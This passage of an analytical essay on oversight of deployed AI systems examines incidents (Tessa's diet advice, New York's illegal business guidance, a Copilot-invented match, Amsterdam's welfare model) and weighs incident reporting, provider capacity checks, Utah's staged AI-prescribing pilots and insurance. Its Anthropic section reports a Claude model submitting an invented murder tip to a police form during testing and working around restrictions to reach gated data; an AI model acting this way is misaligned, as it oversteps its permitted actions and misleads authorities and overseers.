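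They also disagreed about earlier warnings. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, complained that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks such as chips. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording quickly disappeared. Rauws said it had been part of the prewritten material, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it. Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA told Cass about an answer from the generative feature that broke NEDA's guidelines. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant, and he declined to give details, citing a user's privacy.

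In late May, Sharon Maxwell, an eating disorder consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and after a few more questions it advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. She posted about it on social media and sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down less than 24 hours after receiving them.

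NEDA responded quickly once it had Maxwell's evidence, but its monitoring was weak. Both documented complaints came from outside experts who happened to test the chatbot. NEDA was laying off its helpline staff, but they and the helpline's volunteers could probably have recognized the bad advice as easily as Maxwell did, since many had recovered from eating disorders themselves. If NEDA had paid a few of them to read conversations, it might have found the problem months earlier.

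Neither account excuses NEDA. If Rauws is right, the charity had agreed to generative answers and had already seen one go wrong. If Thompson is right, the charity was offering vulnerable people a service without knowing that its supplier had changed how it worked. The sentence giving advice about snacks was removed after the complaint in October 2022, but someone should also have asked who had written it, because the researchers who designed Tessa said they hadn't.

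A current model with good instructions would probably have prevented the incident, because it would not give weight-loss tips to someone who had just asked about eating disorders. But Cass presumably thought it was improving the chatbot when it added the new feature. The feature let Tessa answer more questions, but it also meant that the published studies no longer described the product people were using. This is why the English health standards require a deployer to reassess a tool when its maker updates it. NEDA could have reassessed Tessa only if it knew about the update.

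Switching Tessa off also left people with less help, because the helpline was closing. NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of resources, but Ostroff asked what would happen to the tens of thousands of people who contacted the helpline every year.

### Wrong legal advice in New York

NEDA stopped its chatbot within a day of getting clear evidence that it was harmful, but New York City kept one running for almost two years.

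New York City launched its chatbot for business owners in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI services. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops they could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city.

In this case, journalists did the monitoring. The issue escalated to the mayor at the time, Eric Adams, who answered questions about the errors himself. He acknowledged that some answers were wrong but defended keeping the chatbot online while the city improved it. The city also strengthened its warning that users shouldn't treat the answers as legal advice. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot unusable and said he would shut it down to save money.

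The city therefore failed at the response step because of a decision, not because it lacked staff or missed a message. It had some reason for this decision, since a chatbot that answers most questions correctly may help people who would otherwise not look up the rules. But the city could have blocked questions about tips, vouchers and cash while it fixed those answers, as the first housing charity did with evictions. A warning label leaves the checking to a shop owner, who may have used the chatbot because she didn't know the law.

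A better model would have helped more here than in the other cases. The correct rules were public and fairly stable, so a model that found and read them reliably would have made few of these mistakes. The city would still have needed someone to test the answers regularly to know whether they had improved.

### A football match that never happened

A mistake can also spread because people forget, or never knew, that it came from an AI system. In October 2025 the authorities in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had advised that the visiting fans posed a high risk. Its report mentioned trouble at a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place.

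The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of Parliament that the error came from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and that he had only just found out. The match had taken place two months earlier. The home secretary said she no longer had confidence in him, and he retired that week.

Monitoring failed first. The force had plenty of people who could have looked up the supposed match in a list of results and seen that it didn't exist. But readers are more likely to check a claim if they know a chatbot produced it, and the report evidently didn't make this clear to those who relied on it. The force then had trouble with escalation, because its most senior officer gave Parliament the wrong explanation. It couldn't undo the harm to the fans, who had already missed the real match.

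A model that didn't invent football matches would have prevented this error but probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, because the chief inspector of constabulary found broader problems with the evidence. His review concluded that the force had overstated the threat from the Maccabi fans and understated the danger to them. It described confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. Someone looking for evidence that the fans were dangerous had little reason to question an invented match that seemed to provide it.

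### Amsterdam's welfare model

Organizations also catch faults before they do much damage, although these cases attract less attention. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose more fairly which welfare applications its staff should investigate for errors or fraud. The city tested the model for bias and hired outside consultants to examine it. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on the project in June 2025.

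In the tests, the first version was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who weren't Dutch. The developers adjusted the training data to reduce the difference, and the city tried the new version on real applications in 2023. That version was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigating, and the city abandoned it.

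All three steps worked. The city had defined what it would count as unfair and measured it before and during the pilot. The results reached officials who had the authority to end the project, and they did so after spending about half a million euros. Caseworkers could go back to choosing which applications to investigate, so stopping the model didn't interrupt anyone's benefits.

Amsterdam's success had limits. A pilot on real applications can still expose people to unjustified investigations, and the city's council of welfare recipients had objected to the project from early on. Caseworkers may be biased too, so ending the project didn't ensure fair treatment for applicants. A smaller town might have found it hard to pay for the same tests. If it had bought a finished product, it might have received only the vendor's own results from tests on people in another city.

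Amsterdam was able to protect people from a bad model but couldn't fix the model, so the case also doesn't show that deployer capacity can replace a good model.

### A false tip from Anthropic

Anthropic has more money and AI expertise than any of these organizations, and it builds the models it uses. The company still took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police that one of its models had sent them a false tip about a murder.

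On July 18, 2026, Anthropic ran a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the police information about unsolved killings. The model filled in and submitted the site's tip form. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the tip mentioned "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank.

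Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic contacted them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized the company for taking two months to report the incident.

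Nobody stopped the model from submitting the form, so monitoring failed when it could have prevented the mistake. The cause of the delay afterwards is harder to identify, because Fortune gives the dates of the tip and of Anthropic's call, but not the date when Anthropic discovered what had happened. If Anthropic found the tip in July, most of the delay was in escalation, which a rule on how soon to notify outsiders could reduce. If it found the tip in October, escalation was fast but monitoring was slow, and better software for searching test records could help.

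The test also had no one like the people who exposed the problems in New York and at NEDA. A user who gets bad advice from a chatbot sees it and may complain, but in the test no user was waiting for an answer, and the spam label kept the tip from reaching the police. A company that runs huge numbers of automated tests can therefore cause problems that no outsider will tell it about, and having more staff helps only if some of them look for those problems.

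Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of incident, including cases where Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the tip, but mainly because it was labelled as spam. If it had reached detectives, they could have wasted time on it or given a grieving family false hope.

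Anthropic notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and is changing how it trains its models to make such behavior less likely (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). A better model would have recognized that it shouldn't send the police an invented tip, but testing on copies of web pages with no connection to the real sites would have stopped the tip from reaching the police however badly the model behaved.

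The case weakens any simple claim that rich organizations are safe and poor ones aren't, but resources may still make a difference. Anthropic eventually found the tip and reported it, while an organization that kept no records of its AI agents' actions might never have found it.

### What incident records leave out

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI systems, includes the Kenwood case. Collections like this are useful for learning how systems can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often systems fail, which step fails most often, or which organizations handle failures best.

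The most obvious gap in what we know about these incidents is how many times each system was used. If a charity's chatbot gives three tenants the wrong deadline, that could be three mistakes in 3,000 conversations or in 300,000. In the Kenwood case, we know a little about the total only because the inspector general reported that staff had received thousands of alerts. We still don't know how often the software missed a real gun or how often a canceled alert nearly led someone to call the police.

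News reports also tend to describe the harm in more detail than the procedures. The public knew about the bag of chips and the handcuffs within days, but it took an official investigation to establish that 15 people had received the alert and that a zoomed-in image could have hidden the cancellation. Few incidents get such an investigation. Without it, a reader might conclude that the school had nobody checking the software, when three people had checked it and reached the right answer.

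Incident collections rarely include failures that someone prevented. When the safety staff canceled other false alerts and nobody called the police, there was no story to report. A collection of mostly harmful incidents will therefore contain many more examples of failed oversight than of successful oversight, even if oversight usually works. Amsterdam's case became widely known because the city gave journalists access to its experiment.

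Weak deployers are less likely to notice their failures, which distorts any count of reports. If two housing charities each get ten dangerous outputs a month, the stronger deployer might notice nine and the weaker one three. If both report everything they notice, the stronger one will appear to have three times as many problems, although it does far less harm.

Counting only the cases that did harm doesn't fully solve this. The first charity prevents about 7.3 of the nine problems it notices, which leaves 1.7 harms to report. The second prevents 0.75 of its three, which leaves 2.25. The second charity would look about 30% worse in the reports, when it does more than three times as much harm.

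| Per month | First charity | Second charity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous outputs | 10 | 10 |
| Problems noticed | 9 | 3 |
| Noticed problems that still did harm | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| All harms, including unnoticed ones | 2.7 | 9.25 |

Outsiders can find some of the harms that a deployer misses, but they are more likely to test prominent systems. Maxwell tried Tessa because it was in the news after a national helpline closed. Journalists had an obvious reason to test a chatbot that the mayor of New York had promoted. A tenant who misses a court date because a small charity's chatbot gave her a wrong answer may blame herself and never learn that other tenants received the same answer.

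The cases in this section show that monitoring, escalation and response can each fail separately, sometimes at organizations with plenty of staff. They can't show how common each failure is, because the section includes only incidents that became public. They also can't show whether deployers or models cause more harm, because either a better model or a more careful organization would have prevented most of the incidents. At Kenwood, for instance, the police would have stayed away if the software had ignored the bag or if the principal had seen the cancellation.

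### What a useful report would include

Incident reports would be more useful if they recorded what the organization did as well as what the system produced. The following fields would let readers trace a failure through all three steps.

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of uses during a stated period | Turns a count of failures into a rate |
| Version of the model and system, with the last change and who approved it | Shows whether earlier tests still apply |
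| Times of the harmful output, its discovery, its escalation and the response | Shows where the delay occurred |
| Who noticed the problem | Separates the deployer's own monitoring from luck and outside help |
| Who was responsible for monitoring, with their hours, training and other duties | Shows how much capacity existed in practice |
| Which checks worked and which failed | Records successes such as the review at Kenwood |
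| Who was harmed, and how the organization looked for them | Shows whether there may be more victims |
| What people used while the system was off | Shows whether stopping it caused further harm |
| Any points on which the provider, vendor and deployer disagree | Keeps one party's account from becoming the official version |

The times would often be the most informative part. In Anthropic's case, the date when someone first found the false tip would show whether the company needed better monitoring or faster escalation. For Tessa, the most useful entry would be the date when Cass switched on generative answers, with a copy of any message telling NEDA about it. Cass and NEDA could then discuss their dispute using a written record instead of relying on memory.

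Reports should also cover near misses, meaning failures that someone caught before they did harm. With thousands of canceled gun alerts, a monthly total would be enough for the routine ones. A full report would make sense when a check worked only by luck, as it would have if an officer had happened to see the cancellation on the way to Kenwood.

The second charity is unlikely to have anyone with time to fill in a nine-field form. The provider or vendor could fill in some of the fields automatically, including the version of the system and the number of uses. The charity would then need to add only what its supplier can't know, such as who noticed the mistake and whether anyone reached the tenant.

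Organizations may also have good reasons to keep details private. Anthropic didn't name the agencies whose websites its models had used, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A charity can't publish a conversation about someone's eating disorder. A trusted body could collect the full reports and publish versions without names, as NASA does with safety reports from American pilots. Confidentiality would also make it less risky for a careful organization to admit to more failures than similar organizations do.

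Even with better forms, organizations can't report failures they don't notice. To estimate how many failures go unreported, researchers could choose deployers at random, review a sample of each one's conversations, and compare what they find with what the deployer reported. At the second charity, they would find about three times as many dangerous answers as the staff did.

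## Whether a provider could check capacity, and what a gate would change

Researchers who sampled the second charity's conversations would learn how much its staff miss, but only after tenants had relied on the answers. A provider that wanted to supply only capable organizations would need to assess their capacity earlier.

### What a provider could check

A provider could ask the charity to describe its arrangements, look at records of its work, or test it. The table lists six checks, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

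| Check | What it can show | How an applicant could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Whether managers know what good oversight involves | Copy the expected answers |
| Named responsible person | Whether there is someone to call | Name someone who has no time for the job |
| Safety case | Whether anyone has thought about the hazards of this use | Edit a template or another organization's document |
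| Log-review records | Whether someone reads conversations, and what they find | Fill in the records later, or tick boxes without reading |
| Demonstrated shutdown | Whether someone can switch the system off | Rehearse it with the only person who has the password |
| Timed drill with planted errors | Whether staff notice, escalate and respond, and how fast | Bring in extra staff, if the provider gives warning |

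A provider can make the paper checks harder to fake by asking for details that only a working arrangement would produce. It could ask how many hours a week the named safety officer spends on the job, then phone that person on an ordinary afternoon. The provider would learn more from the answer than from the officer's name. When researchers asked English NHS organizations about their clinical safety work, 22 couldn't say how much time they spent on the required standards, according to BMJ Group.

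A provider could compare a deployer's log-review records with the model's error rate. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, and a charity says its reviewer read 5,000 of them. If she catches every dangerous answer, she should find about five, and the chance that she finds none is less than 1%. If the charity reports none, the provider has a reason to ask more questions.

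The provider can easily verify a shutdown because it can see requests stop arriving. The test is more informative on a Saturday evening than at an agreed time on a weekday. But it covers only the last step, since the charity already knows it has to act.

### A drill with planted errors

A drill can test all three steps at once. The provider's staff could pose as tenants, and the provider could insert a prepared wrong deadline into those conversations only, so no real tenant would see it. The drill would measure the time from when the wrong answer appeared until someone with authority blocked the topic or tried to phone the tenant. Thapa and colleagues include the time from detecting a problem to containing it among their five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure. A drill should also count the time before anyone notices the problem, which may be much longer.

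Suppose the provider plants ten errors over a month and requires the charity to deal with at least five in time. The first charity completes all three steps 73% of the time and the second 7.5% of the time. If the ten errors are independent, the first charity would pass about 97% of the time and the second less than once in 2,000 attempts. Real applicants would be harder to separate, because many would fall between the two. If the first charity's only coordinator took a two-week holiday, the charity might miss several errors in a row and fail, and that failure would reflect a real weakness.

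Drills cost much more than forms. An expert has to write plausible errors about eviction law in the charity's area, and a provider with customers in hundreds of fields would need hundreds of such experts.

### What a cheap check achieves

The effect of a gate depends heavily on the quality of the check. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 organizations apply and 300 have adequate capacity. A questionnaire passes 90% of those 300 and 40% of the other 700. The provider admits 270 capable organizations and 280 incapable ones, and refuses 30 capable ones. Only 49% of the organizations it admits are capable, compared with 30% of all applicants.

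If the check passed only 10% of the incapable applicants, the provider would admit 70 of them instead of 280, and the capable share of all admitted applicants would rise from 49% to 79%. A questionnaire that passed all 300 capable applicants, but still passed 40% of the rest, would raise that share only to 52%. When most applicants are incapable, a provider should therefore focus on detecting the incapable ones whose answers look good.

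A questionnaire is also likely to get less accurate with use. Once consultants start selling sample answers, it might pass 80% of incapable applicants. The share of passing applicants who are capable would then be 33%, barely better than with no gate.

Suppose the capable organizations are all like the first charity and the rest are all like the second. Without a gate, the 1,000 chatbots would cause about 7,290 harms a month. The questionnaire would reduce this to about 3,320, but a lottery that admitted 550 applicants at random would reduce it to about 4,010. Most of the questionnaire's reduction therefore comes from having fewer chatbots, and tenants also lose the good answers the excluded chatbots would have given.

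The questionnaire can still save work as a first step. If the provider gave the more accurate test only to the 550 organizations that had passed the questionnaire, it would admit 243 capable and 28 incapable ones, so 90% would be capable. (This assumes that incapable applicants who write good answers are no better at the test than other incapable applicants.) But the two checks together would turn away 57 of the 300 capable organizations. The provider could recover many of them by letting applicants who fail the questionnaire ask for the test, though it would then have to run more tests.

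The example treats capacity as fixed, but some organizations might hire a reviewer in order to pass. The gate would then do more good than it does in the example. A drill is more likely to have that effect than a questionnaire, because an organization can't pass a drill by writing better answers.

### Why capacity has to be rechecked

An organization can lose its capacity when one person leaves. Suppose each of the 270 capable organizations admitted through the questionnaire depends on one reviewer, a quarter of these reviewers leave each year, and half of the organizations that lose a reviewer find an equally good replacement. After two years, about 207 of the 270 would still be capable. If none of the 280 weak organizations had improved, the capable share of those admitted would have fallen from 49% to 38%.

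The product can change too. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an AI tool after adoption without the scrutiny it got at first. A reviewer who was good at checking fixed replies may not be ready to check a chatbot that writes its own.

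A gate at sign-up would probably not have prevented the police response at Kenwood High School, because the school system had trained reviewers who canceled the alert within about two minutes. Only a drill that traced a canceled alert to the principal's phone would have exposed the problem.

A capacity check when the eating disorders charity adopted Tessa probably wouldn't have stopped it, because the chatbot had only prewritten replies then. Another check when the vendor added generative answers might have stopped it, if that check had covered the charity as well as the vendor.

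Yearly checks would miss many changes like these. A provider could instead require a new check when the responsible person leaves, when the system gets a major update, or when the organization starts using it for something riskier. The provider can see some changes itself, such as a switch to a different model, but it would have to rely on the deployer to report others, such as a caseworker's resignation.

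### What refused organizations would do

Some organizations would do without the model, and at others staff would use their own accounts. Thapa and colleagues describe workers in critical infrastructure using unapproved AI for troubleshooting, writing code and analyzing incidents. They argue that undocumented use is more likely because such organizations are adopting AI faster than ways of assuring its safety are maturing. Nobody knows the full extent of this use, since an organization can't easily count what its staff don't report. Unapproved use isn't always worse than an official chatbot. A caseworker who asks ChatGPT about a deadline at least reads the answer before passing it on, although she may paste a tenant's private details into an account the charity can't see.

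Many charities will never apply to an AI provider because they buy a finished chatbot from a software company, which rents the model from the provider or a cloud reseller. A gate would check only the software company, not the charity, unless the provider's contract required the company to check its own customers. The company would have the same incentive as the provider to approve them, and often less expertise.

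Finally, a refused organization could use an open-weight model, and the best of these are now only months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the current scores of the best open-weight models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

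The practical gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4–6 months behind on public tests, but 8–10 months behind on tests whose data isn't public. These benchmarks also measure ability, and a model can be nearly as able as its rivals but have much weaker safeguards.

A small charity couldn't run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model has 3 trillion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, more than 90 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has.

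Renting the model is cheap, though. In October, Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If each of the charity's 10,000 monthly conversations used 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the monthly bill would be $90. Now that the weights are public, other companies can host the model too, and they may do no monitoring.

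Whether a gate still reduces harm depends on how many refused organizations switch to another model and how much more harm that model causes. Suppose half of the 420 weak organizations that fail the questionnaire switch to a model that produces twice as many dangerous outputs, and they catch no larger a share of them. Those 210 organizations would cause about 3,890 harms a month, the same number as all 420 would have caused with the original model. If fewer organizations switched, or the substitute produced fewer dangerous outputs than assumed here, the gate would still prevent some harm.

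For dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack a power grid, even a few months' delay can be worthwhile because defenders can use the time to fix weaknesses. A delay doesn't help in the same way with wrong eviction deadlines.

### Who would lose access

Whether refusing the second charity would help its tenants depends on what they would do instead. They would lose little if they could reach a legal aid office by phone, but the loss could be serious if the office had a three-week waiting list and the tenants had ten days to respond to the court.

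Utah decided to let companies test AI prescribing because of similar shortages. Most of the state's counties have an official shortage of mental health providers, and up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to care, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. An AI system that seems riskier than a good psychiatrist may still be better than no psychiatrist, though a dangerous prescription can be worse than none.

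A gate would probably exclude more organizations in poor areas, even if it applied the same standard to every applicant. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 applicants serve richer areas and 200 of them are capable, while the other 500 serve poorer areas and 100 of them are capable. The questionnaire would admit 60% of applicants from richer areas and 50% from poorer ones. The more accurate test would admit 42% and 26%, a wider relative gap, because it would pass fewer weak organizations.

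A provider therefore can't make a capacity gate fair just by making it accurate. But that doesn't make the less accurate test fairer. It would leave many more people in poorer areas relying on organizations that don't catch mistakes, and these people may be the least able to recover from one. A tenant without savings, for example, may be unable to pay a lawyer to try to reopen her case.

Poor areas can have capable organizations, as Penda's clinics in Nairobi show. A provider that judged capacity by budget or headcount would wrongly refuse some of them. Applying one standard to every use would also block some uses needlessly. A poor school district with nobody to monitor an AI tutor could still use the same model to draft a lunch menu.

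### Access that widens with results

Utah is testing an alternative to a single decision at sign-up. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive certain rules so a company can try out an AI product. The company may propose safety benchmarks, but the office and the agency that regulates the field must approve them, and the agreement is public, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

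On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne, as KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports. Anything that isn't applied to the skin goes to a human clinician. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

- **First 100 patients.** Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
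- **Up to 500 patients.** The AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
- **After that.** A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets and get written approval from the state. The targets include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

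Some results are available from an older pilot, in which the company Doctronic began using AI in January 2026 to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the others. A second physician then reviewed those, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious.

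If Doctronic had had Nolla's 95% target, it would have failed with the 91% count and passed with the 97% count, so the choice of count could decide whether a system advances. Physicians also disagree with one another at times. According to a State of Utah presentation, they agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. A target should therefore specify who reviews the case and what happens when reviewers disagree.

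The early data came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent evaluation. The same presentation lists changes made during the pilot, including outside validation of the reported data and the removal of one drug. An early update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also said the office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them later.

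In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal, and noted that it could modify or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in the first phase, and the state has so far not treated moving to the next phase as automatic.

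Staged access can miss rare harms. If none of 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3%, since a 3% risk would produce no cases about 5% of the time. With 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6%. In the first stage, two physicians approve every prescription, so an absence of harm is evidence that the AI and the physicians are safe together. The agreement rate is better evidence of how the AI would do alone.

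Another objection is that oversight weakens as use grows. The consumer group Public Citizen warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes episodic rather than continuous. Suppose an update introduces a fault that affects ten of 1,000 prescriptions in a month. A random 10% sample has about a 35% chance of missing all ten. Nolla's rule that a physician reviews every side effect helps if patients notice and report them, but a prescription that doesn't work may not look like a side effect.

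A second renewal pilot, for psychiatric drugs and run by a company called Legion, collects more evidence before oversight loosens. Physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the AI's decisions must match their judgment more than 98% of the time. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, when the match must exceed 99%. The terms published by the Utah Department of Commerce also require the AI to pass a patient to a clinician at once if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

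The second housing charity could manage a version of Nolla's stages. A caseworker might approve the first 100 answers before tenants saw them and read the next 500 within a week. At a minute each, this would take ten hours, compared with 167 hours a month for reading everything. It would catch a leaflet that was wrong about a common type of tenancy. But if one answer in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 55% chance that none of the 600 was, so passing would be weak evidence about rare mistakes or about what the charity does when it finds one. Staged access would test the charity's capacity better if it included planted errors.

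### Shared oversight and paid time

Several charities could also share a monitoring team. Suppose software picks out the 5% of answers that give a court deadline. Each charity then has 500 answers a month to check, which takes a little over eight hours, so one full-time reader could cover 20 charities. She would also notice when the same wrong date appeared at several of them, which no single charity could do.

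The best evidence for sharing a team comes from American hospitals. Those in multi-hospital systems monitor their predictive models far more often than independent hospitals do. In England, according to a BMJ Group report on compliance, researchers want organizations to share good practice and lists of standard hazards, and want the Care Quality Commission, the health service's regulator, to enforce the safety standards. None of this evidence shows how much harm a shared team would prevent, and a team member reading from another city may not know that a local court has changed its procedure.

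The vendor could provide the team instead. It already has the transcripts and knows when the product changes, but it has a reason to call a mistake minor. Doctronic had its own physicians review its AI, which is why outside validation matters. A contract could require the vendor to report every serious error to the charity within a day and let an outsider read a random sample of the transcripts.

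Funding could help a charity build its own capacity, but training alone may not. At Penda, training made little difference to how often clinicians resolved red alerts. Research on England's clinical safety officers recommends a proper career path for them, with several levels of competence. For the second charity, a grant for eight paid hours a month would probably achieve more than a certificate for a volunteer who has no time to read transcripts.

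### Liability and insurance

If a deployer had to pay for the harm its system did, it would have a reason to build capacity even if no provider judged whether that capacity was good enough. An insurer could also inspect the deployer, lower its premium for passing a drill, or refuse to cover it if it never reads its logs. Unlike a provider that sells access, an insurer loses money if it approves a careless customer and has to pay claims.

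In Utah, the law isn't yet clear about who would pay if an AI harmed a patient. The state's agreement with Legion doesn't waive any liability. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI (Marketplace, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). But Mello told Marketplace that courts haven't worked out whether the company behind an AI bears the responsibility that a doctor signing a prescription normally would. An insurer can't price a policy well without knowing which mistakes it will have to pay for, and it has few past claims to learn from.

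Insurance also works only if victims make claims. The second charity's chatbot causes about 111 harms a year and the first charity's about 33. If one victim in 100 makes a successful claim, and each claim costs $5,000, the second charity would cost its insurer about $5,550 a year and the first about $1,630. An insurer could then offer a discount of nearly $4,000 for good monitoring, which would more than pay for 100 hours of review at $30 an hour. If only one victim in 1,000 made a claim, the discount would be less than $400, and the charity would save money by not monitoring.

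Tenants who never learn why they missed a court date are unlikely to sue. Liability is therefore weakest where monitoring is worst, unless someone else looks for the victims. Liability could also close small services, as a gate could, because a charity's managers may be unwilling to run a chatbot that an insurer refuses to cover.
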